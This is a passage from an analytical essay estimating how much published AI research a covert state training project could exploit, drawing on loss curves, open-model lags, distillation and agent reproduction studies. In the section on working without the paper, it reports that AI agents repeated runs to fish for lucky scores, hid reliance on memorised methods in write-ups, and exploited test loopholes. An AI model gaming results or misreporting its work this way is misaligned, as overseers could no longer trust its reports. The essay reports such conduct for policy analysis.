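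A better measurement would hold computing power fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how an AI company could do this. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a 2026 model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations matches what the 2025 methods would achieve with 10²⁶, a gain of about 3x. The company then retrains with the 2026 methods on only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations. The result matches 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations with the old methods, so the gain at constant scale is 2.5x. Davidson proposes the test for a debate about whether AI research could speed up its own progress, but it would also work well here. Declared projects could run old and new recipes at the size of a plausible covert training run and measure the usable gain directly.

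### The acceleration of 2026

All these weights describe a period that may already be over. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of the company's pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss, and lower values are better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a tester calculates it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of text, then averaging the results.

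*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Until a break in February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. It then fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

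This is a large change, but it cannot go straight into the accounting formula, because OpenAI plotted loss against date and an outsider cannot separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more chips. Raschka would have liked to see training compute on the horizontal axis instead. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and that the company admits the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which the newsletter describes as possible but unlikely.

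Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while releasing Anthropic's own loss curve. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning.

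The acceleration would matter most for the inherited share if it came from methods outsiders have never seen. A list of innovations from public papers would then omit the most important recent ones. The loss curve doesn't show how much of the gain rests on published work. Pachocki wrote that even releasing the measurements took some thought, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, so OpenAI is probably not publishing the methods behind them.

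gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements together, and then added the computing power it had not been using. The explanation fits the timing, though gw doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

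If it is right, the break in the curve shows when OpenAI used its discoveries, which came earlier. Under total research transparency, a covert project could have read about each discovery as it happened and used it before OpenAI did. The accounting would then have to include methods that declared projects know about but have not yet used in a large training run.

An agreement could make that backlog much bigger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that if companies may not train models below a certain loss, they will keep finding better methods, and other actors could steal the unused ones or benefit from leaks. If the declared projects have discovered a 100-fold efficiency gain but used only 10-fold of it to stay under a limit, a covert project with a 0.67 share of the discoveries would have a 22-fold gain (100^0.67).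 It would be less efficient than the declared projects could be, but more than twice as efficient as they actually were.

### Weak points in the accounting

The formula treats each innovation as a separate multiplier, but real innovations overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7x by multiplying their individual gains, but measured only 7.9x when they made all the changes together. For the four changes to the original Transformer, they measured a combined gain of 1.33x, compared with 3.55x from multiplying the individual gains. Swapping out one part at a time makes each part look more important than it was. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

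If the overlap shrank every entry's logarithm by the same proportion, the inherited share would not change. But overlap is more likely between closely related components. In the invented example from the start of the section, the architecture and optimiser gains multiply to 4.5x. If together they gave only 2.5x, the inherited share would drop from 0.61 to 0.52, because the overlap would remove progress that the covert project could use in full.

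The Model T problem might also affect the covert project, which would get some parts of the frontier's recipe and have to use older parts for the rest. This mismatched recipe could perform worse than the weighted average predicts. Mismatch may be less of a concern for data, because Patel and Han found that gains from data and models were mostly independent, with a simple sum of the two explaining 88% of the variation in scores. These studies don't include a similar result for software written around a particular chip, where a mismatch seems more likely.

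The list of innovations is incomplete, which limits the precision of estimates based on it. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of 3,360x out of an estimated total of 22,000x, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained, or about 19% of the total on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that data selection, tokenisers, errors in the extrapolation or a long tail of smaller innovations might explain the gap. If a covert project could use 67% of the progress on the list, its overall share could be between 54% and 73%, depending on how much of the unexplained progress transferred. The range would probably be wider for recent years, when leading companies have published less about how they train their models.

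The usable fractions remain a matter of opinion. One analyst might reasonably give a published data-filtering method a fraction of 1 because the code is public, while another might reasonably give it 0.3 because the filtered dataset is not. It would help to split the entry into separate lines for the filtering code, the raw text and the material written by paid experts. Several people could then assign fractions independently and publish their disagreements, and attempts to reproduce individual methods could replace some of the guesses with measurements. This work should start with the data entries, since under Patel and Han's weights each change of 0.1 in the usable fraction for data changes the inherited share by almost 0.07.

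## Evidence from developers that trail the leaders

Several companies are already in a position similar to a covert project's. They have fewer chips than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and know only part of what those companies know, yet they keep producing models that are nearly as good. Many are Chinese and release open-weight models, so outsiders can compare their models with the leaders' and date when each reached a given level of capability. The time they take to catch up is the most direct evidence available of how much a covert project would inherit from published research, although other factors also shorten it.

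### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and proprietary models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each major open release, it counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among earlier flagships, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

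By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day each day until a new release cuts it, so a release-day figure understates the usual lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from January to late May, and found that it was four months. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader was significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the leader. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

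Tests of hacking skill mostly give longer lags. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's estimates, lists a similar lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

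The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, but a lag of about six months overall, so cybersecurity isn't always where followers do worst.

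The measured lag depends more on whether a benchmark's questions are public or private than on which skill it tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, which Epoch AI gives as a reason its own estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. The private benchmarks probably give a better estimate of the lag in general ability.

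### How fast the cost of catching up falls

A developer's lag behind the leaders doesn't measure how much compute it used to catch up. An analysis posted online in December 2025 estimated catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. This is easier to observe than progress at the frontier, where an analyst has to guess how old methods would have performed at a scale where nobody tried them.

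The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For levels five points apart on the index, the author identified each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models. By the median slope, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year. A weighted mean of the slopes, calculated in logarithms with weights the author chose, gave about 60-fold.

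As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That reduction is close to what the 60-fold trend predicts.

The rates for individual levels range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some depend on very few models. At 10 points, the rate is 70-fold with all three record-setting models included, but leaving out one at a time gives rates from 1.15-fold to ten million-fold. At 45 points, the first model was xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

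A critic suspected that the headline figures depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both known for using compute inefficiently. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold a year and the mean fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim, since the overall result was more robust than the individual estimates behind it. The author still put the true rate at about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about seven months to reach an existing level of capability at 60-fold a year, ten months at 16-fold, and more than three years at 2-fold.

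This rate combines everything that makes a known capability cheaper. Published methods are only one source of those gains, so the rate doesn't measure the share of progress that a covert project would inherit from them. The record-setters include the leaders' own cheaper models, and the author deliberately counted gains from training on a stronger model's outputs.

### From a lag to a share

The formula for a fixed delay also turns a measured lag into a share, provided that progress is steady and that the leader and the follower start with the same methods and have equal, unchanging computing power. For a follower that is L years behind after T years,

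s = 1 − L/T

A six-month lag amounts to a share of 0.5 after one year and 0.75 after two. The table gives the shares for the range of lags researchers have measured.

| Lag | Share after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 4 months | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 6.5 months | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 9 months | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

If the lag is constant, the share rises every year, but if the share stays at two-thirds, the lag grows by four months a year. A long enough record of lags could therefore show which description fits.

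The record so far favours a constant lag. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and was four months in early 2026. If followers had inherited a steady two-thirds of progress since January 2023, the best open model would have been about 13 months behind by spring 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in mid-2026. AISI's later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the lag has stayed about the same since.

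The followers were already behind in January 2023, however, which makes their record since then better than if they had started level with the leader. A company that was four months behind then and is four months behind now has multiplied its efficiency by as much as the leader has, so its share over the period is 1.

The gap estimates are also noisy. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports its widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* reports its narrowest gap around DeepSeek-R1, one month later. R1 was one of the first open models to reason at length before answering, and that could account for much of the difference. Even for V3 alone, the gap depends on the choice of benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, scored V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which was only seven months old at the time.

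A change of a month or two therefore means little, but a lag that grew by four months a year would be easy to see by now. If a covert project followed the same pattern, the plan's two-thirds figure would be too high in the first months of an agreement and too low for most of the following decade.

### Unequal computing power

The formula assumes equal computing power, but the followers have much less. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

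The lag can be corrected for this. Let g and c be the yearly growth factors of the leader's algorithmic efficiency and of its compute, and R the leader's compute divided by the follower's. A follower that is L years behind in capability is behind in effective compute by a factor of (g × c)^L. Part of that is the shortage of chips, and the rest is a shortfall in efficiency:

efficiency shortfall = (g × c)^L / R

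s = 1 − log(efficiency shortfall) / log(G)

For illustration, take tenfold algorithmic progress a year, threefold growth in compute and a six-month lag after two years, so that G = 100.

| Leader's advantage in compute (R) | Follower's efficiency shortfall | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 times | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.55 times | 1.13 |

The share in the top row is 0.63, rather than the 0.75 given by the simple formula, because the follower also needed six months' growth in chips to reach the old level. In the bottom row, the follower is more efficient than the leader. Inheritance alone can't produce a share above 1, so the 1.13 means that the follower is also getting efficiency from somewhere else, or that its score overstates its capability.

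Leaders also use much more compute in their final training runs, though comparing total budgets might exaggerate the difference because leaders spend much of their compute on experiments and on serving customers. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 148 on the capability index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the ratio could be well off.

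A steady shortage of chips could also produce a steady lag in capability, which weakens the case for a constant delay in learning new methods. At the growth rates in the table, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be eight months behind even if it knew every method on the day of discovery. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that a steady shortage of chips is why the gap in capability has changed so little.

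This handicap would be worse for a covert project, which under Plan A would start about thirty times behind in compute. The shortage would also shrink any gains that depend on scale.

### Distillation and open base models

Epoch AI finds distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, the most convincing of the ways developers with less compute could keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

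The gain from distillation is hard to quantify. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, they matched the results of pretraining runs several times larger on a test of graduate-level science questions and orders of magnitude larger on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that distillation transfers narrow skills more efficiently than broad ones. Smaller student models also learn less. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute but not a tenfold one, and that followers still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

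A covert project could probably still use distillation, because Plan A leaves frontier models open to customers. Four billion tokens is only about 16 gigabytes of text, which a state could gather through a few ordinary-looking companies. Monitors at the inference data centres might notice the pattern, but a company that asks many hard questions looks much like a legitimate customer. The main limit is that distillation could bring a covert model up towards the level of the declared ones but would reveal little about how to train a stronger one.

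Gains from distillation, which means training on a leading model's answers, count towards the inherited share because the project did not discover them, but they are not an effect of publication, since the project could collect the same answers if every method were secret. The followers' short lag is partly due to this customer access, so using it to measure how fast published methods spread would overstate their speed.

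Followers may also build on one another's weights. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports, from people the writer spoke to, that DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with post-training. This is second-hand, but it fits how quickly several companies reach similar capabilities. A covert project would lose most of this benefit under Plan A, because the open weights from before the agreement would fall further behind each year.

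### Staff and the followers' own research

According to Epoch AI, methods also spread when researchers gossip or move from richer companies to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Researchers also move in the other direction, and the overall flow probably favours the leaders. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

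A covert project would have to rely on people the state could already direct, including those who work at declared projects during the day, because someone who left a declared company for an unnamed employer would attract attention. Under total research transparency, the methods would be public, so the project would need these people less for the methods and more for their tacit knowledge.

Followers stay close to the leaders partly through their own discoveries. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a more efficient reinforcement learning method, and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. A follower's lag reflects these discoveries as well as what it inherited, so an analyst who estimates the inherited share from the lag will overestimate it by the amount the follower discovered itself. A covert project would keep its own researchers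 and could also make discoveries, though from fewer experiments.

Developers that copy the leaders' methods still have to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be hard to explain if the leaders' methods came ready to use.

Benchmark tuning is the one advantage a covert project has no use for. A company gains customers from a high public score, but a state that wants a military advantage needs a model that works on unpublished problems. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is therefore the better starting point for a covert project. It is about twice the public figure, and after two years the simple formula gives an inherited share of about 0.6 instead of 0.8.

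### From today's followers to a hidden one

Today's leaders publish little about how they train their best models, which is a reason to expect methods to spread faster under a publication rule. A lag measured from release omits the months when a leader had a new method but had not yet released a model that used it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. After the release, a follower has to work out what the leader did before it can start a training run, which might take another three months.

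Compulsory publication would remove much of the guesswork and let the follower begin on the day of the discovery. With enough chips, the follower could finish its model at about the same time as the declared project. Even open developers now withhold a lot. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the details about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

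The published lags describe the best of many followers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, but only 23 of them were better than every earlier open model. A state with one covert project gets one attempt, and that project may be more like the median developer than the best one. Amazon is among the largest buyers of AI chips and can hire whoever it wants, yet its model Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders at release, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

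The companies at the top of these rankings are also unusually good at carrying out known ideas. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes Kimi K3 as a case of a Chinese company scaling up familiar ingredients, such as data, architecture and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies improve these ingredients through years of open hiring and daily feedback from users. A hidden team would lack both unless the state moved a whole working company into hiding, and inspectors would have a strong clue if a leading developer suddenly went silent.

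A shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop a hidden team from absorbing published methods. In a month, Plan A's hypothetical covert project could perform roughly 170 times as many operations as it took to train Kimi K2.5. It is unclear whether a few hundred engineers who cannot talk to outsiders could test frontier publications as fast as an industry produces them. If they needed a year where today's followers need eight to ten months, the share of progress they inherited would still reach 0.8 after five years. It would not reach that level if the volume of new work outgrew them and they fell further behind each year. No existing follower has worked under conditions that would show which outcome is more likely.

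## Evidence from attempts to reproduce methods

Trailing companies' progress reflects distillation, hiring and their own research as well as what they learned from publications. A controlled test could isolate what a publication adds. One team would get the publication, another would get nothing, and an evaluator would compare how much of a known efficiency gain each team recovered.

Nobody has run this test with skilled engineers on frontier methods. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own. These results are still relevant because a covert project would probably use agents for much of its research.

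Many of the scores below are not on the logarithmic scale that defines the inherited share. Suppose the old method needs 1,000 GPU-hours to reach a target, the published method needs 250, and a team's attempt at the published method needs 400. The team has achieved 80% of the possible saving in GPU-hours, but 66% of the possible gain on a logarithmic scale, since its gain is 2.5-fold and the published method's is 4-fold.

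### Reproducing a method from a paper

The best human example is an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek described its method, GRPO, and published the results for its R1 model in January 2025, but left out some training details. Two months later, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of applying plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that DeepSeek had also used. The resulting model scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's had scored 47. Before this training, the model scored close to zero, so the plain reproduction recovered about 64% of DeepSeek's gain.

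The team then looked for what was going wrong. The model's answers had become too uniform for it to keep learning, and some of the rewards were misleading. For example, the training treated an answer that ran out of space as a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues added fixes one at a time:

| Change to the training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that were cut off for length | 36 |
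| Let the probability of unlikely words rise faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every word equal weight, so long answers count in full | 42 |
| Drop questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 |

The final version beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. None of the fixes is a large idea, and DeepSeek may have solved the same problems differently. But without the fixes, a competent team with the paper and plenty of chips fell well short of the published result.

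The 64% is close to the AI Futures Project's two-thirds only by coincidence. The 64% measures competition points after a first attempt, and the team had the whole gain within two months. For a covert project, the missing details would have meant a short delay and some extra experiments, not a permanent loss of a third of the progress.

Yu and colleagues also released their code and training data, so the next team could skip the two months. A covert project would benefit from such releases too. Under total research transparency, universities and companies would try to reproduce important methods and publish whatever the original papers left out. A test in which each team works alone therefore understates how much a covert project would eventually recover.

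### Pseudocode, descriptions and papers

How a method is published can matter as much as whether it is published. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using a public competition to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight H100s. Competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three between June 2024 and May 2025. Each of the 21 records has a public training script, so the researchers could give an AI agent one record's script and ask it to match the next record.

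They made 19 tasks this way. An agent received either no hint or one or more of three hints, which were pseudocode (an outline of the code in plain steps), a description of the change in words, and a short paper about it. The score is the fraction of the human time saving that the agent recovered. Without a hint, no agent averaged more than 20%. The table gives the results with hints. Each range covers five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

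| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.40–0.43 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.05–0.18 |
| Description in words | 0.16–0.26 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Short paper | 0.12–0.25 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.06–0.34 |
| All three | 0.24–0.46 | 0.24–0.41 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.10–0.31 |

These fractions are close to shares of the logarithmic gain because the average record made training only about 1.14 times as fast as the one before. At that step size, recovering 46% of the time saved means recovering 44% of the logarithmic gain. An agent that recovered 44% at every step would achieve a 3.3-fold speed-up, compared with 15-fold for the human competitors.

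The models date from early 2025, so today's agents would score far higher. The models also had problems that a skilled engineer would not. R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and broke the code. When one record depended on a new software module, adding the module's documentation lowered the scores of both models tested.

The comparison between hints is more useful. o3-mini, the model that usually did best, recovered roughly twice as much with pseudocode as with a description in words. The code was not one of the hints, because an agent could have copied it and scored 100%. A publication rule that allows only redacted reports may therefore pass on much less than one that releases the code, at least to a project that has trouble filling in the details.

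Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own work, giving it all three hints and starting it on each task from the script it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human script, so most of the drop came from flaws it carried forward.

If a covert project had only papers to work from, its errors could build up in the same way. The average result on single methods would then overstate the share of progress it inherited over several years. Under total research transparency, the project could discard its flawed version and start again from the latest public code. It would lose this advantage if the code needed a sealed dataset or chips that the project didn't have.

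### Working without the paper

Epoch AI tried the opposite experiment in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can match a recent human invention they have never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

SDPO addresses a weakness of methods such as GRPO. A model trained with GRPO attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced SDPO, attributes this weakness to reducing each attempt to a single number. Many training environments also return text, such as an error message, and SDPO uses it to show the model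 which parts of its answer to change.

Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a training method that would beat a strong existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye adjusted for this and got 15%, and even that seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 2%, in effect no improvement.

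Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Any study that uses agents to estimate the inherited share needs someone else to rerun the final method.

While Epoch AI was preparing the results, two newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly, and neither model matched the original.

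The older and newer models also differed in ability, so the difference between them isn't a clean measure of the value of having the paper. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to speed up a training script with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight. A better model can therefore nearly double a team's speed even without a paper to work from.

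A model working from memory may also recall a paper's main idea but forget a setting that makes it work. In one cleaner comparison, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still fell short of the original result. That is one agent with one paper, but together with Fable 5.1's abandoned attempt, it suggests that implementing a known idea can be hard even for a very capable agent.

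A task with faster feedback gave a very different result. In August 2026, Prime Intellect let 18 models work on a version of the GPT-2 speedrun in which they could change little besides the optimiser. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, the longest lasting more than eight days on eight H200 chips. The agents had no internet access or hints, though they knew that a better method existed. The starting recipe needed 3,290 training steps, and the best human recipe 2,600.

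Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, or 80% on the logarithmic scale. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. These are each model's best runs, so a typical run would do worse. The score also counts steps rather than computing power, so it overstates the gains from any method that makes each step slower.

Fable 5 therefore recovered almost nothing in one test and about four-fifths in the other, both times without access to the human solution. In the speedrun, an agent could test ideas quickly and improve its recipe gradually. The winning ingredients all resembled methods already in the research literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. SDPO required a less obvious idea, and the agents could make fewer attempts at it.

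Other tests also suggest that agents do best when they can recombine what they know. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines the best solutions that agents produced for a set of AI research tasks. Of these 252, only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after a manual review. Most combined established techniques, and when agents departed from them, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the test than to find something new that worked.

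*ResearchGym* (2026) removes the main method from five published projects but leaves the data and the older methods for comparison. An agent using GPT-5 improved on the older methods in 1 of 15 attempts. GPT-5 is well behind today's best models, so this result likely understates what current agents can do.

The way agents run experiments also affects how much they recover. Prime Intellect found that almost every model in the speedrun thought of the same good ideas, but weaker models discarded ideas after one unlucky run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against them. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change to how the model's updates are scaled because of errors in its own code. The best agents repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. A covert project with access to every paper would need the same care, because it would also have to decide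 whether a disappointing result was due to the method or its implementation.

### Independent rediscovery

A covert project would eventually discover some of the published methods on its own, so a rule requiring publication does less harm than it otherwise would. Secrecy is also less useful, because keeping a method secret does not stop others from discovering it.

One suggestive case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released an AI-produced refutation on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's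 release, so the model could not have learned the algorithm from it.

Two companies refuted the decades-old conjecture in the same month, plausibly because their models became capable enough at about the same time. If discoveries in AI training also become possible once models are capable enough, a covert project with models nearly as good as the best ones might make many of these discoveries without reading published research.

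There are three reasons to discount the case, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both have vast computing power, while a covert project would start with about a thirtieth of what the leaders had. Testing a new training method requires experiments, possibly large ones, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof. People also hear about striking coincidences far more often than about discoveries that only one company made.

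The events that followed suggest the opposite. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Having the first proof probably made their work much easier. Publication can help even people who already have the skill to make the discovery.

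Some evidence of rediscovery comes from AI research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tests Station, a system in which many agents work without a central manager. Station recovered the main findings of three papers withheld from it, while simpler set-ups missed most of them. One or more of the three papers might have been in the models' training data, but in other tasks Station produced findings that matched work published after that data ended.

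How much rediscovery reduces the effect of publication depends on how long it takes. Suppose methods of equal value appear at a steady rate, and a project working alone finds each one after an average wait of w years, with the same chance of success in every month. After T years, the fraction of the methods that it has found is

1 − (w/T) × (1 − e^(−T/w))

| Average wait for a rediscovery | Found alone after 3 years | Found alone after 10 years | Most that publication could add after 10 years |
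|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 years | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The last column assumes that a project with access to publications gets the full gain from every method at once, so it overstates what publication adds if the project gets less.

The calculation doesn't account for methods building on each other. A project that hasn't discovered the Transformer can't discover improvements to it, so a project working alone would be slower than the table suggests. But its own AI agents would improve over time, which would make it faster.

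The wait also varies widely between methods, which the average doesn't show. The tests with agents suggest that a capable project could find many small improvements alone by trying combinations of known techniques, so publishing those would help it little. A new paradigm might take the project many years to find, so one paper about it could help more than hundreds of papers about optimiser settings. Averages from benchmarks consisting mostly of small improvements would not reflect this difference.

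### A trial that would measure the inherited share

A proper trial would hold the team's ability fixed and change only what the team can read. An organiser could recruit twelve teams of four engineers and give every team the same AI agents and the same amount of computing power. Each team would work on three methods under three conditions:

| Condition | What the team receives | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
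| Nothing | The old recipe and the performance to beat | Algorithmic security, if nothing leaks |
| Paper | The same, with a written description of the method and its results | Filtered transparency with light redaction |
| Paper, code and logs | The same as the paper condition, with the training code and records of experiments, including failed ones | Total research transparency |

The match with the rules is loose. Reading a paper doesn't imitate what researchers say when they go home, for example.

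Testing twelve methods under three conditions takes 36 runs, or three for each team. The organiser would assign the methods and conditions at random, but every team would work once under each condition, so a strong team would raise the results of all three equally. METR's experiment randomises people similarly, but it varies the AI model rather than the reading material.

Every team should know the performance to beat, even teams that receive nothing else, because a covert project could see what the declared models can do. Knowing that something is possible helps a team decide how long to keep trying.

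#### Choosing the methods

The methods would have to be new to both the engineers and their AI agents. Owen and Bye planned their test around a paper that no model had been trained on, but by the time they finished, newer models had been. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), another rediscovery test, checks whether prior exposure raises scores by comparing results on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff, within each level of difficulty. It finds no consistent advantage on the older papers, but its samples are so small that only a strong effect would show.

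Using unpublished methods would be safer. AI companies could share a few under a confidentiality agreement, or researchers could hold back finished papers for several months. The twelve methods should include data pipelines and reinforcement learning as well as architectures and optimisers, roughly in proportion to their contribution to real progress. Some of the data pipelines should come without their datasets, as they would under Plan A.

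#### Scoring

For each run, the organiser would measure how much computing power the old method, the published method and the team's method need to reach the same performance:

recovered share = log(old / team's) / log(old / published)

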